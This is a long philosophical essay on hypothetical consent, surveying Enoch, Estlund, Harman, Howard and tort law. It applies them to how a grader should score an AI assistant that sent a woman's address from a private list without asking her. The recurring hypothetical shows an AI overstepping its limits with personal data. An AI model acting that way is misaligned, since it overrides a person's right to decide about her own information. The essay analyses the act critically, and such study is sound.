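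He does not claim to have proved that hypothetical consent matters. The reply works only where the reasons behind the answer are interchangeable, which depends on the condition. It works for "if she had been conscious" and "if he had known about the bridge", because it doesn't matter why the man would have changed his plans. It is weak for "if he had been rational", because to work out what a rational citizen would accept, we have to ask what there is good reason to accept. If the reason is that life without a state would be terrible, that already supports the state, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing. The difficulty is smaller if "rational" only means choosing effective means to one's own ends, whatever they are.

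Resigned Mara is a problem for the reply even if we set rationality aside. She and willing Mara would both have said yes if asked, but willing Mara would have said it because she trusts her friends, and resigned Mara because she has given up expecting anyone to listen. Few people would treat those answers as equivalent. Enoch allows that actual consent has its power only "within some constraints" on the reasons for it, and hypothetical consent presumably needs constraints at least as strict. The friend's note doesn't show whether Mara's answer would have met them.

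In a shorter reply, Estlund (2018) points out in *Normative Consent and Authority* that the critic has already granted, in the first premise, that the permission rests on hypothetical consent. Finding a deeper ground for the permission cannot show that hypothetical consent is not a ground. This seems right as logic, though it may not satisfy a critic who thinks that a middle step adds nothing whenever we could explain the result without mentioning it. The comparison with chemistry is a more helpful reply to this critic because it describes when a middle step is worth mentioning.

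### Five patients

To find out what hypothetical consent could contribute, Enoch compares five patients who need the same transfusion. Two are Christian Scientists who, in his example, reject transfusions out of religious commitment. Two others are terrified of needles.

| Patient | Answer to the transfusion | Enoch's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses because of her religion | Unsure whether it is permissible, but worse than overriding the conscious anxious patient |
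| Conscious anxious patient | Refuses because of his fear | Unsure, but less problematic |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse because of her religion | Unsure, but more problematic than the other unconscious patients |
| Unconscious anxious patient | Would refuse because of his fear | Permissible |
| Ordinary unconscious patient | Would agree | Permissible |

Surprisingly, it seems fine to treat an unconscious man who would have refused because he is afraid of needles. If this is right, asking whether a patient would have agreed is too crude a test, because it doesn't distinguish this man from an unconscious Christian Scientist, who would have refused on religious grounds.

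Asking what the two patients would have agreed to if they had been rational doesn't distinguish them either, because we can stipulate that a rational version of the man would have no fear of needles and a rational version of the woman would have no religion. Asking how they would feel afterwards doesn't help. The woman's religion might forbid her to accept a transfusion without teaching that it is bad to have received one, so she could wake up content. Enoch thinks the patients' cases would still differ. And if both would be upset on finding out, it still seems less bad to hide the truth from the man than from the woman.

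Judith Jarvis Thomson offered a simpler explanation in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). She argued that what matters is whatever makes a thing worthy of a person's consent. If doctors should leave the Christian Scientist alone, she suggested, it is because surviving in that way would be bad for him. Enoch replies that we can imagine a believer for whom survival would be good overall, and who admits this but still holds that the transfusion is forbidden. Thomson could widen her idea of what is bad for someone to include having others override his faith. But then the person's good would depend on his own commitments, and her view would be close to Enoch's.

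Enoch also sides with Arthur Kuflik, who objected that Thomson set the standard too high. Hypothetical consent can be morally relevant even if it is never necessary or sufficient for anything. Similarly, a good reference can help a job applicant even though it is neither required nor enough to get the job.

Enoch prefers an explanation based on the depth of a desire, which he takes from Harry Frankfurt's work on higher-order desires (desires about one's own desires). The anxious man wants to avoid the needle, but he may also wish he didn't have this fear and hope that his love of life will win out. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse the transfusion and also wants to remain someone who refuses, so Enoch calls giving it to her an assault on her self. If the anxious man passes out, the main problem with treating him disappears because nobody has to hold him down any more, but the Christian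 Scientist's commitment is as much a part of her when she is unconscious as it was before.

The same distinction applies to unwilling Mara. Her caution about her address may be how she has decided to live, or it may be a lingering fear she would gladly lose. She would have refused either way, but on Enoch's account, sending out her address goes against something deeper in her if the caution is how she has decided to live. Someone who knows only that she would refuse cannot tell which it is.

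### A believer who would have given in

If the depth of the patient's commitments explains all this, those commitments seem to be what matters, and hypothetical consent may be superfluous again. Enoch thinks the two are too close to be rival explanations. A Jehovah's Witness who refused the transfusion would have a different faith from the Christian Scientist, but the doctors would have the same reason to hold back. Roughly, both believers would act on a deep commitment of their own if they could.

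Enoch discusses a case, which he credits to Alec Walen, of a man who is as devoted to Christian Science as anyone but has a weak will. If the man is conscious when he is close to death, he gives in and asks for a transfusion, and Enoch thinks the doctors should then provide it. If he is unconscious but would have given in, his deep commitments count against the transfusion, while his predicted answer counts in favour of it.

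Enoch says he has no clear intuition here. He suggests that this man may differ both from a steadfast believer and from a patient with no religious objection. If so, the commitment and the predicted answer each carry some weight. This is weak support, since it depends on a hesitant judgment about one unusual patient. That doesn't worry Enoch, because a defender of hypothetical consent gets most of what she wants even if deep commitments take priority.

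A grader has to distinguish what someone would have said from what she is committed to, because the two call for different evidence. Her replies to similar requests are a fair guide to what she would have said. To find out what she is committed to, the grader would have to know which of those replies she stands by and which she regrets.

For some people, being asked may itself be the problem. Ram Rivlin suggested the case of a patient who badly wants to live but believes that her religion forbids *consenting* to a transfusion, though perhaps not receiving one. She would refuse if asked and might be relieved that nobody asked. Enoch doesn't know what the doctors should do, or even what she is most deeply committed to.

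### Having the last say

Some decisions matter to people even though their deepest commitments don't depend on them. Enoch imagines that his daughter, who worries about his health, won't pass him the salt at dinner. He tells her that he understands the risks, that it is his body, and that he would like the salt. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy by taking a decision that was his. Eating an unsalted dinner doesn't stop him from living by his deepest commitments, so the offence can't be that she alienates him from them.

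The reason to separate nonalienation from sovereignty is that hypothetical consent bears on them differently. It can sometimes replace actual consent when the concern is nonalienation. The unconscious patient still has commitments, and doctors can be true to them by doing what she would have agreed to. But when the concern is sovereignty, only the person's actual decision counts. If the salt is up to the father, it doesn't matter that he would have decided differently under other conditions. Dworkin's objection is correct about sovereignty, and its critics have been thinking of cases about nonalienation.

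The five patients fit this division fairly well. Overriding the conscious anxious man offends against his sovereignty. Overriding the conscious Christian Scientist does the same and also alienates her from her faith. Once a patient is unconscious and can't decide anything, sovereignty is largely no longer at stake, so there is no serious objection to treating the anxious man, but the religious objection to treating the Christian Scientist remains. This also gives a reason for A. John Simmons's view that hypothetical consent justifies only when people would have agreed had they been able to.

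Enoch thinks that in sex, having the last say matters so much that no claim about what a person would have wanted could override a refusal. He says nearly the same about politics. If a dictatorship happened to govern in line with everyone's deep commitments, this would count in its favour, but it would still be a dictatorship. He therefore considers it hopeless to base a state's authority on hypothetical consent.

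Respecting a person's sovereignty can require less when they aren't there to object. In an example from Peter Railton, an editor who corrects an apparent slip in a composer's score in her absence may be respecting her authority over the piece. If she is there and insists that the note is right, he may still think that changing it serves her deeper aims, but he can't claim that he is letting her decide.

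Mara was awake and easy to reach, so her case looks more like the salt than the transfusion. But the father asked for the salt, and Mara never said anything about her address. She made no decision for the assistant to override, as her friend could point out, but that is because the friend kept the matter from her. It would be odd if people could avoid violating someone's sovereignty by making sure she never learned there was a decision to make. Enoch's main cases involve people who refuse or cannot be consulted in time, so they do not settle how much is owed to someone who could have been asked but wasn't.

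His later paper *How nudging upsets autonomy* comes closer to this. A nudge steers people towards an option, for example by making it the default, while leaving the other options open. Enoch argues that nudging need not violate either sovereignty or nonalienation on its own, but that it breaks the connection between them, so that people no longer live by their own commitments *because* they had the say. The argument seems to apply to an assistant that predicts people perfectly. Willing Mara's address would go exactly where she would have sent it, but not because she chose to send it there.

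### When it is legitimate to go hypothetical

Moving from what people do accept to what they would accept is a form of idealisation, which Enoch considers legitimate if it still serves the original reason for the theory. Suppose a theorist says that to be red is to look red. Things sometimes look red in odd lighting when they aren't, so she says instead that red things are those that would look red to normal observers in good light. If she connected colour with appearance because she wanted a theory about what actual observers see, she is only dodging the counterexamples and should give up the theory.

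We apply the test to consent by asking why actual consent matters in the case at hand and whether hypothetical consent would serve the same purpose. Some of the three conditions used so far do better on this test than others.

The condition "if asked" changes the least about the person. For the unconscious patient, consent would mainly have protected her commitments, and imagining her awake doesn't change them. Even this condition needs some refinement, because the frightened man's answer would have expressed a fear he disowns. Enoch therefore prefers conditions that bring out the desires people identify with and, to some extent, filter out those they are alienated from. But where consent matters because the decision belongs to someone, as with Mara's address, "she would have agreed if asked" fails the test. It gives others a reason to expect her to agree, but they can still ask her.

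The "if informed" condition also meets the concern about nonalienation. The man at the bridge presumably wants to reach the other side alive, so the missing fact helps him get what he already wants. The bystander only has to hold him until an interpreter arrives, and then the man can decide for himself. If he still wants to cross after hearing about the danger, he has no missing information for the condition to correct, like the father who knows about salt. Or suppose Mara would have refused only because she thought her former colleague was on the guest list. Then it may be true that she would have agreed if informed, but her friend could have told her who was coming, though that would have given away the surprise.

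"If rational" is the weakest condition. The Christian Scientist might have no religion if she were fully rational, so a doctor who consults that imagined version of her ignores the commitment that consent was supposed to protect. The condition also does nothing for sovereignty and is the most vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument. Someone who says that Mara would not have minded if she had been reasonable is mostly giving his own opinion about how much privacy matters.

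Hypothetical consent also has little basis when the person does not exist yet. In *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, Singh (2019) considers would-be parents who argue that their potential children would consent to the harms of existence for the sake of its benefits. He rejects this defence, drawing on Seana Shiffrin's consent-based argument against procreation. Enoch's account raises a further difficulty, because a potential child has no commitments that an answer could be true to.

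A doctor who knows her patient is well placed to apply these distinctions, but institutions may not be. Enoch notes that we may not want the state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments or to decide which of their desires are peripheral. In this respect, a company whose software grades thousands of incidents is more like a state than a doctor.

### Reasons for oneself and permissions for others

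Stark defends a limited role for hypothetical consent. She distinguishes theories about what people morally ought to do from theories about what the state may force them to do. If someone would have agreed to a principle in a fair and well-informed discussion, this can give them a reason to follow it voluntarily. But Stark holds that nobody may force them to follow it without their actual consent. In politics, she argues, hypothetical consent can show that a principle is legitimate, but showing that a particular person must obey it takes a further argument. For example, Canada's laws may be legitimate, but an American in the United States has no duty to obey them.

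She also answers the objection that the underlying reasons alone justify the principles, so that hypothetical agreement adds nothing. The objection assumes that ideal people would choose certain principles because those principles are already just. On the reading she prefers, no standard of justice exists independently of a fair procedure, so the fact that people would choose the principles under that procedure is part of what makes them just.

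The second idea is difficult to apply to Mara, since her likely answer to one request is not a fair procedure for choosing principles. The first idea does apply. Mara's likely agreement might be a reason for her to let the matter go, but it would not give the assistant permission to send her address, so a grader assessing the assistant could not use it to lower the grade. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can also give other people reasons, and his best evidence is the unconscious Christian Scientist. The fact that she would have refused treatment seems to give her doctors a reason not to treat her, even though they don't share her religion and gain nothing from respecting it.

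### Refusals that don't count

Hypothetical consent usually substitutes for consent that was never given, but Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, uses it to nullify a refusal. In his example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. It would be wrong of Joe not to agree. If authority always required consent, he could escape hers by despicably refusing. Estlund concludes that Joe is under her authority whether he agrees or not, because his refusal is null. He calls this normative consent, meaning that a person can come under authority because it would have been wrong to withhold consent to it.

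He uses "authority" to mean the moral power to require an action by commanding it, which is more than being good at giving advice. Suppose the attendant tells Joe to fetch bandages, but Joe correctly believes that they should secure the drinking water first. He should still fetch the bandages unless the stakes are very high, because she is in charge.

The argument depends on a symmetry between consent and refusal. Everyone accepts that consent is sometimes null, for example when given under threat. Many also think that consent can be null for moral reasons even when it expresses the person's will, so nobody can consent to become a slave. Estlund asks why no such standards should apply to refusals. If Joe's refusal would have made no difference, it can't matter whether the attendant had time to ask him.

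Critics object that the imaginary consent adds nothing, because whatever makes refusal wrong would establish the authority directly. Estlund calls this the bypass objection and answers it with the point about premise 1. Enoch thinks normative consent is especially vulnerable to the objection because its condition is itself a moral one. "If Joe had done what he ought to do" raises the question of why he ought to do it, just as "if he had been rational" did for the citizen. Estlund can reply that refusals normally do block authority, so it is informative to say that this one did not. That explains why consent belongs in the account, but the authority still depends mostly on the wrongness of refusing.

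Another objection is that the theory appears to respect people's wills but actually ignores them. If eating a sandwich is someone's only permissible option, we learn nothing about his appetite from the fact that he would have eaten it had he acted rightly. Estlund responds by distinguishing two ways to work out what a person would consent to. The first uses the person's actual attitudes. For example, if surgeons must either remove a comatose saxophonist's fingers or let a disease spread that would end his singing, they should consider whether he cares more about playing or singing. The second uses a general standard, such as what any rational or moral person would accept. Only the first has a good claim to involve the person's own will. A severity scale like the one OpenAI published uses the second, because it refers to what "a reasonable user" would object to.

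Normative consent can sometimes depend on a person's real attitudes. For example, Jen has told Len that she will help him clean the garage some Saturday soon, and whether she may refuse this Saturday depends partly on what else she wants to do. But Estlund does not think his theory needs this link. He accepts that the distinctive part of the theory is, if anything, opposed to letting the will decide, since it implies that some refusals have no force. This gives up much of what made consent attractive as a basis for authority. Edmundson (2011) makes a similar criticism, arguing that consent theories, including normative consent, have too few of consent's virtues to justify political obligation.

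Estlund does not treat every wrongful refusal as null, so the theory may not help Mara's friend, who might argue that it would have been churlish of Mara to refuse twenty well-wishers and that her refusal would therefore have been null. In Estlund's example, a dog has settled in a neighbour's yard, and the neighbour refuses to let its owner in, purely to annoy him. The refusal is wrong, but if the dog is safe and will soon move, the owner must stay out. Refusals of physical contact also keep their force even when they are wrong. Estlund suspects that people have a weightier interest in not being interfered with than in not having duties to obey, and he concedes that he has yet to explain exactly which wrongful refusals keep their force. Sending out Mara's address uses something of hers and does not command her to do anything, so even a spiteful refusal would probably have stood.

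## Whether a harm the victim would have accepted is less serious

Suppose the assistant had no permission to send out Mara's address, and nothing she would have said if asked can create that permission afterward. The grader still has to give the act a severity score, and Mara's likely answer might affect how serious the act was even if it could never have made the act permissible.

### Consent that mitigates without permitting

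Actual consent sometimes makes an act less seriously wrong without making it permissible. Enoch gives the example of boxing. Someone might think that boxing does so much damage that it is wrong to punch even a willing opponent, but hardly anyone who thinks this would consider the punch as bad as hitting an unsuspecting stranger.

Even when an act is forbidden whether or not the victim would have accepted it, how serious it is has practical consequences. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, points out that consent can change how much compensation someone owes, how much weight a reason has, and whether other people should intervene. A passer-by may drag an attacker away from a stranger, but would need a better reason to climb into a ring and stop a fight that both boxers want.

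The idea that consent comes in degrees is central to Tom Dougherty's recent work, and Enoch thinks other philosophers sometimes neglect it. Some consent may only make a wrong less serious, falling between valid consent, which removes the wrong, and worthless consent, which changes nothing. Consent under mild pressure is the most plausible example. If a man lends his car because his friend threatens to sulk all weekend, the friend treats him badly, but not as badly as if the friend had taken the car without asking.

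Even serious threats may not completely invalidate consent. In Enoch's main case, a thug threatens to beat a man up unless he pays, and the man pays. The thug has no right to the money. But the victim may later be proud that he chose the safest course for himself and others, and people can be proud in this way only of something they did. In another case, similar threats lead the man to hire a bodyguard, who is still fully entitled to his fee.

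Enoch's explanation is that people always consent to one thing *rather than another*, usually without stating the alternative. The robbed man agreed to pay rather than be beaten, but the thug would be entitled to keep the money only if the man had agreed to pay rather than be left alone.

However, the boxer gave imperfect consent by climbing into the ring, and the robbed man did so by handing over his money, but Mara gave no consent. The fact that imperfect consent makes an act less wrong therefore doesn't show that a prediction of what she would have accepted does too. Enoch moves from boxing to hypothetical consent with the word "similarly", and claims only that hypothetical consent *could* make an act less wrong without permitting it, so a separate argument is needed to show that it does.

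### The argument for a discount

The argument can be built from Enoch's account of deep commitments:

1. The seriousness of a wrong depends partly on how far the act goes against the affected party's own commitments.
2. An act that she would have accepted goes against her commitments less than the same act would have if she would have refused it.
3. Therefore, other things being equal, an act that she would have accepted is a less serious wrong.

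The conclusion compares two people who suffer the same act, only one of whom would have accepted it. It doesn't imply that the act was permissible or minor.

Enoch seems willing to apply this even to sex. He considers someone in a long relationship who wakes a partner with a sexual touch, where nobody has refused anything. He suggests that hypothetical consent may make this permissible, and adds in a footnote that even if it can never make sex permissible, it might affect how seriously impermissible the act is. The remark is tentative, and since he thinks consent to sex matters mostly for the sake of sovereignty, any reduction in seriousness would be small.

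He supports premise 1 mainly by comparing the unconscious Christian Scientist with the unconscious man who is afraid of needles. Both would have refused, but their reasons differ in depth.

The word "partly" is important in this premise. Gardner (2017), in *Reasonable Reactions to the Wrongness of Rape*, returns to the imaginary case where a man rapes a sleeping woman and nobody ever finds out. He compares rape with breaking a promise. The strongest reason to keep a promise is often that someone relied on it. But they relied on it because it was already binding, so there must be a more basic reason to keep it. This reason may be weak on its own. For example, it hardly matters if someone breaks a promise that everyone has forgotten.

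Gardner and Shute asked whether rape, like lying, is only a slight wrong in itself, with most of its seriousness coming from the victim's trauma. Their example of a rape that caused no trauma outraged readers, whereas nobody is similarly outraged by a lie that no one hears. Gardner concludes that the underlying wrong of rape is itself very serious. Readers' reactions to one example are informal evidence, but it is hard to imagine a survey finding otherwise.

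How much less serious, if at all, the victim's acceptance makes a harm therefore depends on the type of act. Much of the wrong in rape remains however the victim reacts, so it would be perverse to judge a rape much less serious because of a guess about what she would have accepted. Using someone's address for party invitations is closer to breaking the forgotten promise. That is at most a minor wrong, and most of it may depend on Mara's attitude.

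Some people would reject premise 1 for certain acts because they think the seriousness of those acts doesn't come in degrees. Gardner mentions the slogan "rape is rape", which some people take to mean that courts should ignore differences in the consequences for victims. He traces it to the 1970s campaigner Del Martin and points out that her argument referred to the trauma victims suffer, so she seems to have accepted that trauma affects seriousness. Anyone who denies that seriousness comes in degrees would have no reason to use a scale from 0 to 10 in such cases, with or without a discount.

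Premise 2 is true in most cases but not all. People sometimes accept things that go against their commitments, as the weak-willed believer and perhaps resigned Mara would. The premise needs to say that the person would have accepted the act *for reasons she stands by*. With that change, the argument covers willing Mara and excludes resigned Mara, but the friend's note no longer gives enough information to apply the argument.

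### The wrong of not asking

Enoch reports the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked, but would resent someone taking it without asking. The colleague would probably have said yes to a request, but the borrower didn't make one, and it seems strange to give the borrower credit for an answer he avoided seeking.

The slighted Mara is in the same position as the colleague. She would have let twenty guests have her address rather than go without a party, but she would not have agreed to the assistant taking it from a private list instead of asking her.

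Enoch suggests asking what an ideal adviser would want for the colleague as he actually is, when nobody has asked him, instead of what the colleague would say if asked. The adviser knows that he hates people helping themselves to his things, and would tell the borrower to leave the book alone. Enoch applies the same test to sex. Even an adviser who thought that sex would be good for someone would plausibly not want her to have it without her actual consent, because some of our deepest commitments about sex concern who decides.

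On this approach, premise 1 covers wanting to be asked, along with other commitments. The argument for a discount then gives a mixed result for slighted Mara. The guests' having her address fits her wishes, which makes the wrong less serious, but how they got it goes against her wishes, which makes it more serious.

The objection still applies, though less strongly, to willing Mara, who doesn't mind. The decision about her own address was hers, and someone else made it. If having the final say matters apart from how people feel about losing it, a small wrong remains, and no discount for her willingness should remove it. The same is true of the easy-going householder who would have been amused by a stranger's nap.

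If the friend pleads that Mara was certain to say yes, he also has to explain why he didn't ask her. The surer he was of her answer, the less he had to lose by asking, and if he wasn't sure, he had little basis for relying on it. He can answer that asking would have spoiled the surprise, but that excuse would be just as good if he had no idea what she would say.

### Counting the same preference twice

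A grader that measures harm by preferences already counts Mara's attitude. In the earlier example, compared with having no party, sending the address did no harm to willing Mara and two points of harm to unwilling Mara. The difference came entirely from how each felt about people having her address. If the grader then lowers willing Mara's total because she would have accepted the act, it counts her attitude twice.

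Anyone who defends the discount has to show that the victim's acceptance reduces something other than the harm. Enoch stipulates that survival would be equally good for the unconscious Christian Scientist and for the unconscious patient who has no objection to transfusions. Treating the first still seems morally different from treating the second. If both benefit equally, the difference must lie in how much the treatment wrongs each of them.

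The stipulation that the two outcomes are equal is controversial. On a purely preference-based account, the Christian Scientist's wish to avoid transfusions helps determine how good each outcome is for her, so we can't simply assume they are equal. Enoch avoids this problem by separating what is good for a believer from what her religion forbids, but a grader that measures harm by *all* of a person's preferences can't do this. Such a grader should count her acceptance once, when it estimates the harm, and not discount the harm again.

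The alternative is to measure harm by interests such as safety, health and money, and to count her preferences only when judging how seriously she was wronged. This method seems better for an automated grader because it makes clear what the friend's note can change. Either method is consistent on its own, but a grader that switches between them tends to give the note too much weight.

Distress should be considered separately from the wrong that caused it. If Mara sleeps badly after learning who has her address, the lost sleep is a harm, even though it resulted from her preferences. Counting both the lost sleep and the sending of her address isn't double counting, because sending it would have been wrong even if she had slept well.

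### What the assistant knew

A different objection is that Mara's likely answer affects how culpable the assistant is but not how serious its act was. We think better of people who consider what others would want before doing something to them. On this view, hypothetical consent matters only through what the person acting believes about it.

Each boxer knows that the other is willing, so the boxing example doesn't show whether consent reduces the blame, the wrong or both. Simons's envious magician, who didn't know that the escape artist was willing, is to blame but has not committed battery. *Actual* willingness can therefore reduce a wrong even if the person who acts doesn't know about it.

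We can test hypothetical consent in the same way. Suppose a doctor gives transfusions to two unconscious strangers and can't find out what either believes. One turns out to be a Christian Scientist. The doctor is blameless in both cases, and we can stipulate, with Enoch, that survival was equally good for both patients. Yet the doctor would probably feel that she owed the Christian Scientist some explanation, and perhaps an apology, that she didn't owe the other patient. If this feeling is appropriate, the cases differ in something other than blame or harm. A critic can attribute the feeling to bad luck, as when a careful driver feels terrible about an accident he couldn't have avoided. The example is some evidence for premise 1, but it won't persuade someone who thinks such feelings are only natural.

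Even if the example succeeds, the objection is right that the friend's late note has no bearing on culpability, and an assistant that never considered Mara's wishes gets no credit for being lucky. If the assistant had found an old message in which Mara seemed happy for her friends to share her address, it would be less to blame, even if she turned out to be unwilling. But whether the act went against her commitments depends on what is true of her, regardless of when anyone finds out.

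### If acceptance lowers the grade, refusal should raise it

The argument for judging a harm less serious when the victim would have accepted it rests on a comparison with someone who would have refused. But that comparison gives just as much reason to judge the harm more serious for the person who would have refused. Enoch uses the comparison this way when he says that giving the Christian Scientist medical treatment is an assault on her self.

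If a grader lowers its score when the victim would have accepted the harm but doesn't raise it when she would have refused, its scores will be too low on average. Suppose that sending out someone's address without asking is a wrong of 1 if she would have accepted it and 3 if she would have refused, and that half of all people would accept. A grader that knows nothing about the person should give the average, which is 2. If it learns that she would have accepted, it should lower the score to 1, and if it learns that she would have refused, it should raise it to 3, so the average across many cases stays at 2. A grader that only lowers scores will give the first group 1 and leave the second at 2, for an average of 1.5, which is a quarter too low.

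The discount should also be smaller when most people would agree. Suppose that 80% of people would accept. The starting grade is then

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

Learning that the victim would have accepted the harm lowers the grade by only 0.4, because the starting grade already reflects that most people would. Learning that she would have refused raises it by 1.6. The discount is therefore small in the cases where people are most tempted to give one, when "anyone would have said yes", and the increase for the few who would have refused is large.

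A grader could start everyone at 3 and never have to raise a grade. It would then assume that people would refuse unless there was evidence that they would accept. This is also consistent, and it may suit a grader that usually hears only from the person who gave the instructions. But the symmetry remains, because the starting grade already includes the increase for refusal.

Refusal may deserve more weight than acceptance, since a person's refusal protects her while her acceptance only makes an intrusion less bad. Acceptance can lower the grade only so far, because not asking her was still wrong, and there is no obvious limit on how much worse a violated commitment can make an act. But this difference justifies larger increases than reductions, so it doesn't support a grader that gives only reductions. Level 3 of OpenAI's published scale already counts objections that nobody has voiced, and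 a grader that works this way has no good reason to ignore what the unwilling Mara would have said.

### Being glad afterwards

After the party, the friend might ask Mara about it and send the grader a second note saying that Mara was glad. This note seems much better than the first because it reports an attitude Mara actually has. It is less clear what the note shows about the act.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines how people use later gladness to make decisions. She once chose to work on a paper instead of going to a film because she would be glad of it the next day, which seems sensible. A fourteen-year-old deciding whether to have a baby could reason the same way. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad she had it. Her gladness will be reasonable and based on no false beliefs, but Harman thinks it obviously doesn't show that she should conceive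 now.

Harman rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which says that a person should already prefer whatever she can reasonably expect to prefer later, if the later preference will be reasonable and she won't be in a worse position to judge. Harman argues that attachments change what it is reasonable to prefer. The young mother's love for her child makes it reasonable for her to prefer a world with the child in it, even if her life would have gone much better had she waited. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so she doesn't have this reason.

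Harman concludes that later gladness about a choice is evidence that the choice was right, but that other facts can defeat this evidence. The gladness no longer supports the choice if it would be unreasonable or rest on misleading information, or if it comes from love for someone or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

Knowing how glad someone is doesn't help much either. Harman describes a mother of four who can barely cope and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. If she has the child, she will find it unbearable to imagine the child not existing. If she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad that she was prudent, so she would feel more strongly after making the worse choice. A grader should therefore not give Mara's friend a bigger discount because she was thrilled rather than just pleased.

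Harman's examples concern people's own choices. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) applies the idea to choices that people make for others. One of its opening examples is a surprise birthday party for John, where the reasoning is that we may throw the party because he will be glad we did. Howard points out that this could only show that the party is an acceptable way to treat John. His husband, who had planned to cook him a nice meal, may still have a complaint.

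Howard takes one case from the writer A. J. Liebling, who described an old French clown whose father had broken the boy's legs so that he would walk comically. The clown was grateful. Howard thinks the father was obviously not justified, even if he could have predicted his son's gratitude. Part of the problem is that the injury helped make the son someone who would approve of it. John Rawls raised a similar worry about a psychiatrist who uses shock treatment to change a patient's philosophical beliefs, where the patient then endorses the treatment.

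Howard thinks that Rawls dismisses such cases too quickly. Piano lessons can also produce the tastes that later lead a child to approve of them, and we don't usually object. She holds that besides predicting whether someone will approve, we must consider how they would feel in the other futures open to them. The clown would presumably have been at least as glad with his legs intact. If Mara's friend had asked her first, the Mara who felt slighted would have enjoyed the party just as much and had nothing to resent. Her gladness therefore doesn't show that sending the address without asking was better than asking.

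Howard also separates accepting a result from endorsing the decision that led to it. She imagines a father who gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and wins four times as much. The child may be very happy with the money and still think that his father should never have gambled it. Similarly, Mara can be glad of the party and still think that the assistant should not have used the private list. The friend's second note would have to say that Mara thought using the list was fine, and it would be awkward to ask her about that at her party.

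Even a sincere endorsement wouldn't be consent. Howard mentions a doubt that anyone can consent to something after it has happened, although some philosophers defend the idea. Mara can certainly let the matter go afterwards. That changes what others owe her now, such as an apology, but the assistant still acted without knowing that she would let it go.

Her later attitude is most useful for estimating harm. If she slept well and had a good time, that is strong evidence that the incident did her little harm. It is weaker evidence of whether she would have agreed beforehand, because people who would have refused sometimes enjoy the party anyway.

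### Three scores for one party

If acceptance affects harm, wrong and blame differently, a grader can score each separately. The *setback* score measures damage to Mara's interests, including lost sleep and fear. The *violation* score measures how far the assistant took a decision that was hers to make and acted against what she cares about. The *culpability* score measures how much the assistant was to blame. Each score goes from 0 to 10, and the numbers are again invented. The violation score is 2 before the grader knows anything about Mara's attitude.

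| Version of the case | Setback | Violation | Culpability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing Mara | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Slighted Mara | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Resigned Mara | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Unwilling Mara, who sleeps badly and changes her locks | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Willing Mara, after a guest leaks her address and the former colleague turns up | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Unwilling Mara, where the assistant had good reason to expect a yes | 2 | 3 | 1 |
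| Willing Mara, where the assistant expected her to refuse | 0 | 1 | 7 |

In the first four rows, culpability stays the same because the assistant knew the same things each time. Willing Mara's attitude lowers the violation score to 1 rather than 0 because nobody asked her. Slighted Mara would get the same reduction, but her resentment at not being asked cancels it out. Resigned Mara gets no reduction because her yes doesn't show that she wants people to have her address. Her score should arguably be higher, since the friend is now one more person who didn't ask her.

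The leak changes only the setback. Willing Mara would have let the guests have her address, but she wouldn't have agreed to an evening with the former colleague at her door, so her acceptance doesn't affect that part of the grade. The last two rows keep Mara's attitude the same and change what the assistant believed, so only the culpability score changes.

Suppose a grader instead adds the three scores and halves the total whenever the affected party would have accepted the act. In the leak case, the total is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 before the note arrives and 4.5 after. If the grader had kept the scores separate, the note would have lowered only the violation score, by one point, for a total of 8. The extra 3.5-point reduction discounts the frightening evening and the assistant's carelessness, neither of which Mara would have accepted.

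In the last row, the assistant expected Mara to refuse and went ahead anyway. The total is 0 + 2 + 7 = 9 before the note and 4.5 after it, so an answer the assistant didn't expect halves its total. This is a bad result for anyone who grades AI systems to predict their behavior, because the next person may well refuse. With separate scores, the 7 would remain.

Even three scores lose some information. Slighted Mara and resigned Mara have the same scores, but an apology might be enough for slighted Mara. Resigned Mara has probably heard many apologies, and it would help her more if someone asked her next time and accepted a no.

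## How the law treats acts the victim would have allowed

Courts already separate something like these three scores. Liability depends mainly on whether the defendant violated someone's rights, criminal guilt usually also depends on what the defendant knew or believed, and compensation depends on how much worse off the victim is. What the victim would have allowed can matter to all three, but a court that accepts the argument that the victim would have allowed the act usually lets the defendant off completely instead of calling the act a lesser wrong.

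### Presumed consent in tort law

Touching someone without her consent can be battery if it injures or offends her, and locking her in can be false imprisonment. Both are torts, civil wrongs for which the victim can sue. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises American law in its Restatements, and Simons led the drafting of the volume on these torts. He quotes a 2017 draft that excuses some acts under what he calls presumed consent. The person acting must be justified in going ahead without actual consent, and must have no reason to believe that the other person would have refused if given the chance.

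Most of Simons's examples are minor acts. Ellen taps a stranger, Roberta, on the shoulder in a cinema to ask her to turn off her phone, and the tap aggravates an old injury. A camper puts a sleeping bag over a companion who has fallen asleep by the fire and is shivering. Another camper hears drunken strangers nearby and padlocks his sleeping friend inside the cabin for a few minutes while he goes to talk to them. Roberta and the sleepers have not agreed to anything, and nobody could reasonably think they had. Simons would still not hold Ellen or the campers liable, though he would hold Ellen liable if she had known that Roberta would object.

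A broader rule would drop the requirement of justification and let people act whenever agreement was likely. Simons rejects this because reliable guesses would then replace asking. A doctor could treat patients according to what most patients want, and a lover could do whatever most partners would allow. The guesses might be right nearly every time, but the few people who would have refused would lose the chance. Simons wants the law to require actual consent wherever it is feasible to get.

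Custom does much to settle when going ahead is justified. A basketball player may give a team-mate a pat on the buttocks after a good shot, but Simons thinks the case would be much closer if the pat came from an opponent or another player's parent. It also helps if the contact is minor, if it benefits the person touched, and if she can easily object. A 2019 draft refers to "prevailing social norms", as Geisinger (2021) notes in *Does Saying “Yes” Always Make It Right?*

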